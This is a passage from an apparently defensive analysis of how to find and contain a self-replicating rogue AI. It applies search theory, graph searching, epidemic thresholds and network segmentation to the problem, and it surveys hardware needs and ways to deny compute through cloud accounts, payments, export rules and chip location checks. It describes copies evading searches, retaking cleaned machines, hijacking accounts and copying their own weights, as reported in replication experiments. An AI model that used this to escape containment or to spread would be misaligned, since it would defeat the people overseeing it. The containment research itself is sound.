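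With 2,500 tests a day, belief propagation also stopped the epidemic even when the tests missed 31% of infections, while ordinary tracing controlled it only when they missed 19% or less. Missing contacts did more damage than poor tests, and when only 60% of people used the tracing app, belief propagation delayed the epidemic and lowered its peak but did not stop it.

Missing contacts would probably be the main weakness in tracing a rogue AI as well. Many machines keep no useful logs, and owners may not share the logs that do exist. A machine with no recorded connection to a known copy should therefore still get some prior probability of being infected, based on factors such as a suitable GPU, an unpatched flaw or a password shared with an infected machine. The weighted scenarios in the Air France search are a reasonable way to combine these clues.

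### Copies that move

Unlike a wreck, an AI may move between one day's search and the next. Suppose a copy is on server A with probability 0.6 or on server B with probability 0.4. The staff can check one machine a day, and a check always finds a copy that is there. Overnight, a copy on A would move to server C, which they can check the next day, and a copy on B would move somewhere they cannot search. Checking B first and then C is certain to find the copy, while checking A first finds it with probability 0.6.

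Checking A today gives the best immediate chance of finding the copy, 0.6, but checking C tomorrow would not raise that chance. Checking B today and C tomorrow is certain to find the copy. Search theorists call a plan *myopic* if it takes the best immediate chance each time. Washburn's *On a search for a moving target* (1980) also gives a case where the myopic plan is not the best one.

Scott Brown's *Optimal Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Time and Space* (1980) gives the general condition. A place's weight in a given period is the probability that the target is there and that the searches in all other periods, earlier and later, fail to find it. A plan is optimal if and only if each period's effort is the best possible against a stationary target with these weights as its location probabilities. In the example, tomorrow's check is certain to find a copy that is on A today, so A's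 weight for today is zero.

A computer can find such a plan by starting from the myopic one and revising each period in turn until the plan stops improving. *Numerical Optimization of Search for a Moving Target* (Stone, Brown, Buemi and Hopkins, 1978) reports a test of this method on a simulated target that moved south for eight hours. The best plan spent most of its first hour's effort around the edges of the likely area, to surround the target. After one hour it had a 31.1% chance of detection, against 35.7% for the myopic plan, but after eight hours it was slightly ahead, with 93.2% against 92.6%.

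They found that myopic plans were nearly as good in many situations, though not all. This helps a security team that does not know how long its search will last, because a myopic plan can continue for any length of time. INFORMS reports that Navy patrol aircraft using a computer system based on Brown's method were about twice as likely to detect a submarine as with manual planning.

Unlike a submarine, a self-replicating AI can appear in a new place without leaving the old one. We can still use Brown's condition if we follow lines of descent. A line survives only if every copy along it goes undetected, and the expected number of surviving lines has the same kind of formula as the chance of missing a moving target. Each machine's weight for a given day is then the expected number of final copies that would descend from a copy there and escape every other search. This works while free hosts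 are plentiful and copies reproduce independently. Alan Washburn's later *Search for a Moving Target* extends the algorithm to aims other than detection.

If the aim is to find as many copies as possible, having several at once changes the basic rule very little, because the staff can replace the probability of a copy in each place with the expected number there. However, Richardson listed searches with several targets and false targets among the problems that still needed work in 1986. Brown's method also assumes that searchers can divide their effort as finely as they like and switch places freely between periods, but a security team may need a day to get access to another company's servers.

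### Copies that react to the search

All these plans assume that the target's movements don't depend on the search. *Optimal Search for Moving Targets* (Stone, Royset and Washburn, 2016) states this assumption for its main results and leaves targets that try to avoid being found to a brief final chapter. An AI or the person who released it might learn where the staff usually look, and the places with low prior probabilities would then become the most likely to hold a copy.

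*Search games* deal with this by treating the hider as a second player who wants the search to take as long as possible. Suppose one machine takes an hour to inspect and another takes three, and an inspection always finds a copy. If the hider knows which order the staff will use, it can pick the machine they inspect last, and the search takes four hours. If the staff choose the order at random, starting with the one-hour machine a quarter of the time, the search takes 3.25 hours on average wherever the copy is. The hider does best by choosing at random too, using the three-hour machine three-quarters of the time.

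*Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* describes the same tendency in larger games, in which hiders prefer places that are slow to search and where searches often miss them. With *n* places, the searcher never needs to choose at random among more than *n* search orders. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, identified cases in which one fixed order does as well. They consider this useful in practice because searchers who follow a fixed order don't second-guess themselves when a random choice turns out badly.

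A hider with several objects can also try to make each discovery uninformative. In every numerical example in *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (2017), the searcher learned nothing about the hider's best strategy as the search went on. The paper conjectures that this holds generally but does not prove it.

A self-replicating AI has less freedom than these hiders. It can only use machines that it can break into and that have the hardware to run it, and logs it doesn't control may record its connections to other copies. Staff can spend most of their time on the machines that the hardware and logs suggest are most likely to host it, and choose the remaining checks at random so that every machine has some chance of being searched.

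## Clearing connected machines without letting copies return

Surviving copies can retake cleaned machines, as the Toronto worm was designed to do, so a team working through a network one machine at a time could end up cleaning the same machines repeatedly. *Graph searching*, the branch of mathematics that studies this problem, gives an order for clearing connected places and the number of places that searchers have to hold at once.

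### Searching a cave for somebody who keeps moving

Torrence Parsons put the problem into mathematical form in 1976. He got the idea from an article in a caving journal about finding an explorer lost in dark caves (Fomin and Thilikos, 2008, *An annotated bibliography on guaranteed graph searching*). He asked how many searchers it takes to be certain of finding the explorer, even if the explorer is trying to avoid them.

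In the version mathematicians now use, the caves are a *graph*, a set of points joined by links. Every link starts *contaminated*, as if filled with poison gas. A searcher can appear at a point, disappear from one, or walk along a link to the next point. Walking along a link clears it. If an unguarded route joins a cleared link to a contaminated one, the gas flows back at once and the cleared link is *recontaminated*. The *search number* is the fewest searchers needed to clear the whole graph.

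A variant called *node search* suits computers better because copies occupy machines, not cables. Searchers clear a link by standing at both ends, without moving along it. Each searcher corresponds to a *guard*, a machine that staff have cleaned and are holding, for example by keeping it disconnected, so that no copy can enter or pass through it. Once staff release the machine, it is as vulnerable as before. Search numbers under the two sets of rules differ by at most a small constant, and the figures below are for node search.

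### From a line of machines to a full network

Clearing five machines connected in a row takes two guards. Staff guard machines 1 and 2, then move the first guard from machine 1 to machine 3. Machine 1 stays clear because its only neighbour, machine 2, is still guarded. Staff then move the guard on machine 2 to machine 4, and continue this way to the end of the row. With only one guard, moving it from machine 1 to machine 2 would let a copy on machine 2 move back to machine 1. A row of 1,000 machines takes longer to clear but still needs only two guards.

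If the line closes into a ring, copies can also reach cleared machines from the other direction, so clearing it takes three guards. One stays on the first machine while the other two work their way around the ring. A star, in which one central machine (the hub) connects to all the others, needs two guards. One stays on the hub while the other visits the outer machines in turn.

A tree is a network without loops. The smallest tree that needs three guards has seven machines, arranged as a central machine with three arms of two machines each. Staff can start at the tip of one arm and finish at the tip of another, but they have to hold the centre while they clear the third. Holding the centre takes one guard and clearing the arm takes two. In larger trees, connecting three branches that each need the same number of guards to one machine raises the number needed by one. The smallest tree that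 needs four guards therefore has 22 machines (3 × 7 + 1). The smallest that needs eight has 1,822, so no tree of 1,000 machines needs more than seven.

In a *full network*, every machine can reach every other directly. Staff cannot release any machine until they hold all of them, because a copy on any machine they don't yet hold would move straight back. A full network of 1,000 machines therefore needs 1,000 guards. The Toronto test network was a full network, so clearing its 33 machines with certainty would have taken 33 guards.

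Fomin and Thilikos report that computing the search number is fast for trees but NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every network. A security team with a tangled network would probably have to settle for a good plan without knowing whether it is the best one.

### Why a good plan never loses ground

A line of machines takes few guards to clear because the boundary between cleared and uncleared machines is small. *From Pathwidth to Connected Pathwidth* (2010) informally describes pathwidth as a measure of how closely a network resembles a line. To calculate it, we arrange the machines in a sequence of overlapping sets. Each pair of linked machines must appear together in at least one set, and a machine that drops out of the sequence may not return. The pathwidth is one less than the size of the largest set, in the arrangement that keeps that set as small as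 possible.

For five machines in a row, the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}, so the pathwidth is 1. These sets are also the successive positions of the two guards. The same is true of every network, so the number of guards needed is the pathwidth plus one.

The match depends on a theorem that LaPaugh (1993) proved for Parsons's game in *Recontamination does not help to search a graph*. Giving up a cleared area and retaking it later never reduces the number of searchers needed. If 20 searchers can clear a graph, then 20 can do it without losing anything they have cleared. Kirousis and Papadimitriou extended the theorem to node search. A security team that can spare only 20 machines at a time therefore gains nothing from a plan that cleans some machines twice.

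LaPaugh's theorem applies when searchers can jump to any point. In *connected search*, the cleared area has to stay in one piece, as it would if staff could reach machines only through others they had already cleaned. *Searching subgraphs* (2026) notes that in this version, allowing recontamination reduces the number of searchers needed on some networks. Fomin and Thilikos also cite networks where keeping the cleared area connected takes almost twice as many searchers. Staff can avoid this increase if they can log in to every machine over a separate management network.

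### If the guards can see the evader

Parsons's explorer is invisible, but in *Graph Searching and a Min-Max Theorem for Tree-Width* (1993), Seymour and Thomas studied a fugitive whom the guards can always see. The number of guards needed is then the *treewidth* plus one. Treewidth is like pathwidth, except that the overlapping sets may branch like a tree instead of forming a line. Every tree with at least one link has treewidth 1, so two guards can corner a visible fugitive in a tree of any size. They can do this because they always know which branch to enter. LaPaugh's result also holds for this game.

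Their theorem also gives a way to prove that a given number of guards is too few, which is to find connected pieces of the network that all touch or overlap one another, such that the guards can't have someone in every piece at once. In a full network of 20 machines, each machine counts as a piece. Nineteen guards always leave one machine free, and the fugitive can reach it from anywhere, so the network still needs 20 guards even when they can see the fugitive.

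Good monitoring would help less against a population of copies than against a single copy that moves around, because when every branch of a tree has a copy, the staff can't skip any branch. Monitoring would reduce the number of guards needed only in the parts of the network that it shows to be clean.

### From one fugitive to a population of copies

Parsons's evader is invisible, moves at unlimited speed and knows the searchers' plan in advance. To be certain of catching it, the searchers must treat every place it could be as occupied. This set of places is the contaminated area, and it grows in the same way whether one evader might have moved to a machine or a copy has actually spread there. A plan guaranteed to catch the evader is therefore also guaranteed to clear copies that have spread to every machine they can reach.

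Unlimited speed is the most pessimistic of these assumptions, since even at the laboratory pace an AI needs about 54 minutes for each new copy. *Lions and Contamination* (2026) studies a game in which contamination and searchers ("lions") both move only one link per step. A connected network can always be cleared with one more lion than its pathwidth, but some networks need fewer than their pathwidth would suggest, and letting cleared areas be recontaminated can help. Fomin and Thilikos report Petrov's proof that, in a continuous version, a single searcher can clear any network if the evader is slow enough and the searcher can change speed and direction infinitely often.

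The theory's assumption that every released machine is still vulnerable is also pessimistic. If staff close every route into a machine before releasing it, the machine stays protected as if a guard had been left there permanently. Closing every route is hard, though, when the AI keeps looking for new ones.

Other assumptions favour the defenders, namely that guards never fail, cleaning always works, nothing arrives from outside, and the staff have a complete map of the links. In practice, a copy that steals an administrator's password may create links to hundreds of machines that no network diagram shows. Fomin and Thilikos also list games in which the fugitive can remove a searcher by moving onto the searcher's position. An AI would do something similar if it took over the machine the staff were using to run the clean-up.

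### Cleaning without guards

Most organisations can't keep large numbers of machines out of service, so they clean the infected ones they find and put them back, and some are infected again. As with the reproduction number, containment requires removing copies faster than they spread, but whether removal is fast enough now depends on how the machines are connected.

Suppose an infected machine infects each clean neighbour at a rate β (beta) per day, and staff clean each infected machine at a rate δ (delta) per day, so an infection lasts 1/δ days on average. The network's *connection matrix* is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked machines and a 0 for every other pair. Its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If every machine has *d* links, each extra step multiplies the number of routes by *d*, so λ₁ equals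 *d*.

The outbreak dies out quickly if:

β/δ < 1/λ₁

Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008) derived this threshold in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* by treating each machine's chance of infection as independent of its neighbours'. This is an approximation, because a machine next to an infected one is more likely to be infected. In simulations on six networks, including maps of email contacts and the internet, infections died out below the threshold and survived above it. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) still starts from the same formula.

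Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley (2005) proved the part about dying out without the approximation, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*. They compared the outbreak with a simpler one in which a machine can catch several infections at once, which can only overstate the spread. In the simpler outbreak, expected infections shrink whenever βλ₁ is below δ. This gives a limit on how long an outbreak among *n* machines lasts on average, however many are infected at the start:

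average time to die out ≤ (ln *n* + 1)/(δ − βλ₁)

In a full network of 1,000 machines, where every machine connects to every other, λ₁ is 999. If infections last one day and each copy makes 0.75 new copies a day when every other machine is clean, βλ₁/δ equals the reproduction number, 0.75, and the outbreak disappears within about 32 days on average. Ganesh and colleagues showed that an outbreak above the threshold in a full network can last for a time that grows exponentially with a power of the number of machines.

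The condition also covers outbreaks in which cleaned machines become immune. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié (2008) showed in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that if δ/β is larger than λ₁ and few machines are infected at the start, few will ever be infected.

### What hubs do

In a star with *m* outer machines, λ₁ is the square root of *m*. If the hub has the value *x* and each outer machine has the value *y*, the definition of an eigenvalue gives λ*x* = *my* and λ*y* = *x*, so λ² = *m*. A star of 1,000 machines has 999 outer machines, so its λ₁ is 31.6, although its machines average only about two links each.

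Suppose infections in this star last ten days. At the threshold, β is about 0.0032 per day. An infected hub infects about 31.6 outer machines before staff clean it, and each of those has a 3.2% chance of infecting the hub again. The product of these two numbers is 1, so the infection just replaces itself through the hub. Cleaning the hub every day on average, instead of every ten days, would reduce the product to 0.1 and add work on only one machine.

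Real networks also have hubs. The internet map that Chakrabarti and colleagues used has 11,461 separately run networks with an average of 5.7 links each, but its λ₁ is 75. An infection could therefore persist at about a thirteenth of the spreading rate you would expect from the average number of links.

For the star, the threshold is not a sharp cutoff. Chakrabarti and colleagues' approximation puts the change from dying out to surviving exactly at 1/√*m*, but Ganesh and colleagues proved that at any fixed multiple of this value, the time to die out still grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. A rough calculation suggests that the difference matters little in practice. At *c* times the threshold, about *c*√*m* outer machines are infected when staff clean the hub, and each has a chance of about *c*/√*m* of reinfecting it. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−*c*²), which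 is 37% at the threshold but only about one in 8,000 at three times the threshold. In the latter case, the outbreak will probably end, but only after staff have cleaned the hub thousands of times.

This model probably exaggerates the effect of hubs for a self-replicating AI, because it gives a machine with 999 links 999 times the spreading rate of a machine with one link. That is reasonable for a worm like Code-Red, but an AI that takes a day to copy itself will take a day on a hub too, unless the hub has much faster hardware. If each copy makes a fixed number of new copies and chooses evenly among its neighbours, the condition for dying out is R < 1, whatever the shape of the network.

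Hubs are still worth protecting first, because they often hold passwords for many other machines and copies may have to pass through them. But the machine with the most links is not always the best one to protect. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe two fully connected groups joined by a single bridge machine. Immunizing the bridge lowers λ₁ by 0.0315, about twice as much as immunizing any other machine, even though the bridge has few links. That is a tiny reduction from the original 6.803, because each group can keep an infection going on its own. Protecting the bridge stops copies from crossing between the groups but does not clear either group.

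### How much cleaning it takes

The threshold assumes that staff clean every infected machine at the same rate. They could do better by cleaning one machine at a time in a sensible order. *An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2014) shows how much this helps.

Their answer depends on the *cutwidth*, W. Suppose every machine is infected and staff clean them one at a time, with no reinfection. At each step, copies could return along any link between an infected machine and a clean one. The peak number of these links depends on the cleaning order, and the cutwidth is the lowest peak that any order can achieve. Staff can clean a line of machines from one end to the other with only one such link at any time, so its cutwidth is 1. In a network of 1,000 machines that are all linked to each other, any order reaches a peak of 500 × 500 = 250,000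 such links at the halfway point, so the cutwidth is 250,000.

In the theorem, time is measured so that β is 1, and the staff can divide a total cleaning rate *r* among the machines as they like. Let Δ be the largest number of links on any machine. If *r* is at least 4W and at least 16Δ log₂ *n*, then for large enough *n*, removing the infection takes at most 26*n*/*r* on average, whichever machines are infected at the start. No policy can average less than *n*/*r* when all the machines start infected, so this bound is within a factor of 26 of the best possible.

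The policy in the proof cleans nothing until at most *r*/8 links join infected machines to clean ones. It then fixes an order and puts all the effort into the next machine on the list. If a new infection appears, staff deal with it before going on, and if too many appear, they go back to waiting. Waiting can make sense mathematically. When every second machine in a line is infected, nearly every link can spread the infection, so it may be quicker to let the gaps fill and then clean from one end. A security team could hardly justify waiting with a rogue AI, which might do damage on every machine it reached.

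In *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?* (2015), Drakopoulos and colleagues proved a result in the other direction for networks where the number of links per machine is capped and the cutwidth is at least some constant times *n*. If every machine starts infected and *r* is below a certain smaller constant times *n*, the clean-up has at least a 50% chance of taking time exponential in *n* under any policy. Together, the two theorems mean that when the number of links per machine is capped, a cleaning rate growing more slowly than *n* can clear the network quickly only if the cutwidth also grows more slowly than *n*. Drakopoulos and colleagues conjectured in 2015 that the cleaning rate always has to be proportional to the cutwidth, even when the cutwidth is small compared with *n*.

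This theorem doesn't cover full networks, because the number of links per machine grows with the size of the network. But *A lower bound on the performance of dynamic curing policies for epidemics* (2015), by the same three researchers, notes that clearing them also takes exponential time, and that the order of cleaning makes no difference because all the machines are alike.

An example illustrates what exponential time means in practice. Suppose that all 1,000 machines in a full network are infected, that each copy makes one new copy a day when all its targets are clean, and that staff clean 100 machines a day. The staff gain ground at first because most attempts to spread hit machines that already have a copy. At about 887 infected machines, new infections also reach 100 a day, and progress stops. The staff would start gaining again only if the number fell below about 113, which is extremely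 unlikely to happen by chance. New infections peak at about 250 a day, when half the machines are infected, so the staff would have to clean more than 250 a day to get past that point. The theorem's guarantee requires cleaning about 1,000 a day.

The next table compares the three measures for networks of 1,000 machines.

| Network | Guards needed at once | λ₁ | Cutwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 2 | 1 |
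| Ring | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 2 | 31.6 | 500 |
| Full network | 1,000 | 999 | 250,000 |
| 50 separate groups of 20 | 20 | 19 | 100 |

The star has a low search number because a guard on the hub stops the outer machines from infecting one another. Its cutwidth is high because, once staff have cleaned half of the outer machines, an unguarded hub could reinfect them along about 500 links.

These theorems depend on staff always knowing exactly which machines are infected. *The Cost of Uncertainty in Curing Epidemics* (Hoffmann and Caramanis, 2017) shows that with a test that is 99% accurate, infections that could be removed quickly with perfect knowledge can take exponential time or need a far larger budget. Staff waste effort on clean machines if they act on every alarm, but the infection can spread while they wait for more evidence. Existing tests that detect AI work on GPUs have false-alarm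 rates above 1%, so the cleaning rates calculated here are probably too low.

Finding the best order is also hard. *Dynamic Curing and Network Design in SIS Epidemic Processes* (2022) gives a method that runs in a reasonable time, but its guarantee requires a cleaning rate larger by a factor of about log² *n*, where *n* is the number of machines. For 1,000 machines, that factor is about 48, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

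### Dividing the network

Segmentation, or splitting a network into groups that cannot reach one another, changes these figures more than extra staff would. Clearing 1,000 fully connected machines with certainty takes 1,000 guards at once, which amounts to shutting everything down. If the same machines are split into 50 isolated groups of 20, staff need only 20 guards because they can clear one group at a time. At an hour per group, the work takes 50 hours, and no more than 2% of the machines are out of service at any time.

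Segmentation also helps staff who have no guards. In the example where 100 cleanings a day could not clear the full network, the same staff could clear the 50 groups of 20 machines in a little over ten days, because new infections within a group never exceed about five a day and cleaned groups stay clean.

Dividing a network does not slow each copy's spread at first. A copy that could make one new copy a day among 1,000 machines may do the same among 20, until it runs out of targets. Copies also keep running in groups that staff have not yet cleaned, and those with internet access can attack machines elsewhere. Staff would therefore want to cut each group off from the outside as well, at least until they have cleaned it.

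Dividing a fully connected network of 1,000 machines into 50 separate groups of 20 cuts the possible links from 499,500 to 9,500, a 98% reduction. Many of the lost links were probably never used, but anything that has to reach every machine, such as logins, backups, software updates and the monitoring itself, needs an exception.

Each exception creates a hub. If one login server stays connected to all 1,000 machines, clearing the network takes 21 guards instead of 20, because one guard has to stay on the server from start to finish. In the model where infection spreads along each link at the same rate, the server raises λ₁ from 19 to 42.5, so defenders would have to clean machines more than twice as fast.

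A known link between two groups adds little work. After clearing the first group, staff keep a guard on its end of the link, put another on the far end, and then release the first guard. Twenty guards are still enough. An unknown link is much worse, because staff release the first group while a route into it is still open. Under Parsons's rules, copies would immediately retake all 20 machines.

At realistic copying speeds, copies might not return through a missed link. Suppose a forgotten link joins a machine in the first group cleaned to one in the last group, which is cleaned about two days later. If each copy makes one new copy a day and chooses evenly among its 20 neighbours, the chance that the copy on the uncleaned machine uses the link during those two days is about 10%. At the laboratory pace of nine copies a day, it is about 60%. Cleaning the groups faster, or going back to check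 the early ones, would reduce the risk.

Forgotten links become much more dangerous in larger numbers. If each of the 1,225 pairs of groups has a 1% chance of a forgotten link, there are about 12 such links, and the average group is connected to only about one other. If the chance is 5%, there are about 61 links, and they join roughly 44 of the 50 groups into a single network. The staff would have missed only one in 8,000 of the links they meant to cut. A company that plans to rely on segmentation should therefore test it before an outbreak by trying to connect from each group to every other.

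Machines with public internet addresses can often contact one another directly, so they form a nearly fully connected network. Nobody has the authority to divide that whole network, although some governments can cut off a national one, as a later section discusses. Defenders can therefore realistically aim to clear machines with certainty only within one organisation's network. On the open internet, they have to remove copies faster than the copies spread, or deny them the hardware they need.

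## Which hardware can host a copy, and who can deny it

Denying hardware works only if copies need hardware that somebody controls. Memory is the main limit on where a copy can run, because a model needs all its weights in memory to work at a useful speed. It also needs working memory for the text it is handling:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. *Quantisation* rounds the numbers so that each takes one byte (8 bits) or half a byte (4 bits). This shrinks the model but usually makes it a little less accurate.

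Most of the working memory goes to the *key-value cache*, which holds intermediate results for every token the model has read. Suppose a model has 64 layers that each store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token. One token then takes 64 × 2,048 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, and a context of 50,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes. An agent breaking into a machine could fill that much context with the output of its commands.

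### From a gaming card to eight servers

A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter has 54 gigabytes of weights. With 13 gigabytes of working memory, it needs 67 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 13.5 gigabytes and the total is 26.5, which fits on a 32-gigabyte gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090.

Qwen3.5-122B, the largest model that Air and colleagues copied, takes up 119 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. The two Nvidia H100s that ran it had about 41 gigabytes left for working memory. The model's full name, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, indicates that it uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token. This makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because different tokens use different parameters and all the parameters have to stay in memory.

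Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take 5,000 gigabytes. A copy would need at least 64 H100s, or eight standard servers with eight GPUs each, joined by a fast network. Renting them would cost $115,000 to $184,000 a month, at the $5 to $8 an hour that Air and colleagues give for a pair of H100s.

A more capable copy can therefore usually run on fewer machines. Suppose one in 50 of the machines an AI can break into could run a small model, but only one in 10,000 belongs to a cluster that could run a frontier model. The frontier model would have to succeed 200 times as often per attempt to spread as fast as the small one. The trade-off is weaker between model generations, since Qwen3.6-27B replicated more often than Qwen3.5-122B despite being less than a quarter of its size.

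### How many copies the world's chips could run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation. It also reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at that time, up from 63% in early 2024.

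These figures give a rough ceiling on how many copies could run at once. The table assumes that every H100-equivalent has 80 gigabytes of memory and runs only copies of the AI.

| Model | H100s per copy | Copies on all AI chips | Copies on chips outside the five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1 | 16 million | 4.6 million |
| 122 billion parameters, 8-bit | 2 | 8 million | 2.3 million |
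| 5 trillion parameters, 8-bit | 64 | 250,000 | 72,500 |

A real outbreak would fall far short of this, because copies would get only the chips they could rent or break into, and most of those are busy with other work. But the calculation also leaves out some capacity. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure speed rather than memory. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, yet the 80-gigabyte version can hold just as large a model. With 4-bit weights, one H100 could hold three separate copies of the 27-billion-parameter model. The stock of chips has also grown since the end of 2025.

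The 29% outside the five companies includes smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI and Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Huawei's chips as Chinese-owned, along with most of the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls. It leaves out smuggled chips, so the true Chinese total is higher. Most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China, out of reach of American cloud companies and regulators. Counting these chips by speed understates how many copies they could hold. For example, Nvidia's H20, one of the export models, has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15% of the H100's speed.

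Epoch AI's estimates cover chips built for AI, not gaming cards. If, for illustration, 10 million home computers each had a 32-gigabyte gaming card, they could run 10 million quantised copies of the 27-billion-parameter model. That is more than twice the number of 16-bit copies that would fit on the AI chips outside the five companies. No cloud provider could switch off the copies on home computers.

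### Cutting off accounts, downloads and money

Epoch AI counts the chips an AI developer rents as the cloud company's, which is useful here because the cloud company can switch them off. Epoch AI reports that, as of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Meta has no cloud business, so a copy could not rent its machines and would have to break into them.

The next table lists six ways to deny hardware, roughly from the fastest to the slowest.

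| Measure | Who acts | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Cloud provider | All copies rented through one account | Other accounts, hijacked private machines |
| Identity checks | Cloud provider | New accounts under invented names | Stolen identities, willing accomplices |
| Refusing known weights | Model-sharing site, cloud provider | Downloads of a known model | Copying from host to host, altered files |
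| Payment blocks | Bank, card company, cryptocurrency exchange | Further rentals | Hijacked machines, prepaid credit |
| Location checks | Chip maker, data centre | Chips moved without permission | Copies on chips that have not moved |
| Renewable chip licences | Licence issuer | All work on a chip once its licence expires | Older chips, chips from other makers |

A cloud provider can suspend an account within minutes under its ordinary terms of service. This stops every copy running under that account, including undetected ones. The decision is harder when a copy has taken over an innocent customer's account, because suspending the account also shuts down the customer's own systems. A narrower tool would help in that case, such as the one from the software company MuleSoft described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. It lets an operator halt a single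 request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs, but it would do little against a copy that runs on its own hardware and doesn't use those credentials.

Suspending an account achieves little if the AI, or the person behind it, can open another the same day. Identity checks are meant to prevent this. The Department of Commerce (January 2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or hold accounts. Companies would have to collect names, addresses, the means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to manage the account, according to the National Law Review. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

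These records would be at least as useful after an outbreak starts. Once staff find one copy, they can look for other accounts that share its payment card or internet address. But the checks would have covered only foreign customers, and somebody who releases an AI on purpose could pass them with a genuine passport.

The United States now restricts some cloud customers, but for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, had held in earlier opinions that renting out computing power was not an export. Companies in China could therefore legally use chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will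 provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, enough for 760 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model or 11 copies of a 5-trillion-parameter one. The rule also depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it would not apply to an AI using an account stolen from a company in France.

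Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that these data centres and their suppliers must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. Some data centres will therefore know their largest customers better, but a copy that rents one or two GPUs is unlikely to attract that scrutiny.

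The proposed Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips. Latham & Watkins reports that the House passed it on 12 January 2026, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) says it was still in Congress at the end of July. The bill too is aimed at countries such as China and Russia.

Model-sharing sites and cloud providers could refuse to store the weights of a model that a rogue AI is using. They could recognise an exact copy by its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but any change to the file changes the hash. Blocking downloads would have affected only a minority of the successful Palisade runs, because in most of them the agent copied the weights directly from its own machine. It would also cut off everyone using the same model for ordinary work.

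Sites can remove files under their own terms, but US export law no longer has a specific control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule created one for certain models in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation, and a November 2026 rule formally removed the control, according to Morrison Foerster.

Payment blocks work against copies that run on rented hardware. With $10,000 and a GPU that costs $1.50 an hour, an AI could run one copy for about nine months or 100 copies for less than three days. To keep growing by renting, it has to bring in more money as fast as it adds copies. Banks and card companies can already stop payments they suspect are fraudulent, and freezing one source of money could stop copies at several cloud providers at once. Payment blocks would not stop copies on hijacked machines, because the AI pays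 nothing to use them.

### Checks and licences in the chips themselves

Chip makers can check where their chips are by measuring how long they take to answer a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip must be within 100 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem closer unless somebody fakes its replies.

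Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server readings and signal delays to estimate whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), or roughly 1% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best (cited in Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*).

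A location check would not reveal a copy on a hijacked server, because the server has not moved. It would mainly help later, when defenders need to know who has a particular chip. It could also keep chips from secretly passing to owners who would ignore a request to shut a copy down.

No US law yet requires location checks. The draft Chip Security Act would require some way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. This could mean inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the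 company could meet them. Nvidia didn't comment, but its plans for Fleet Intelligence suggest that at least a rough check is feasible.

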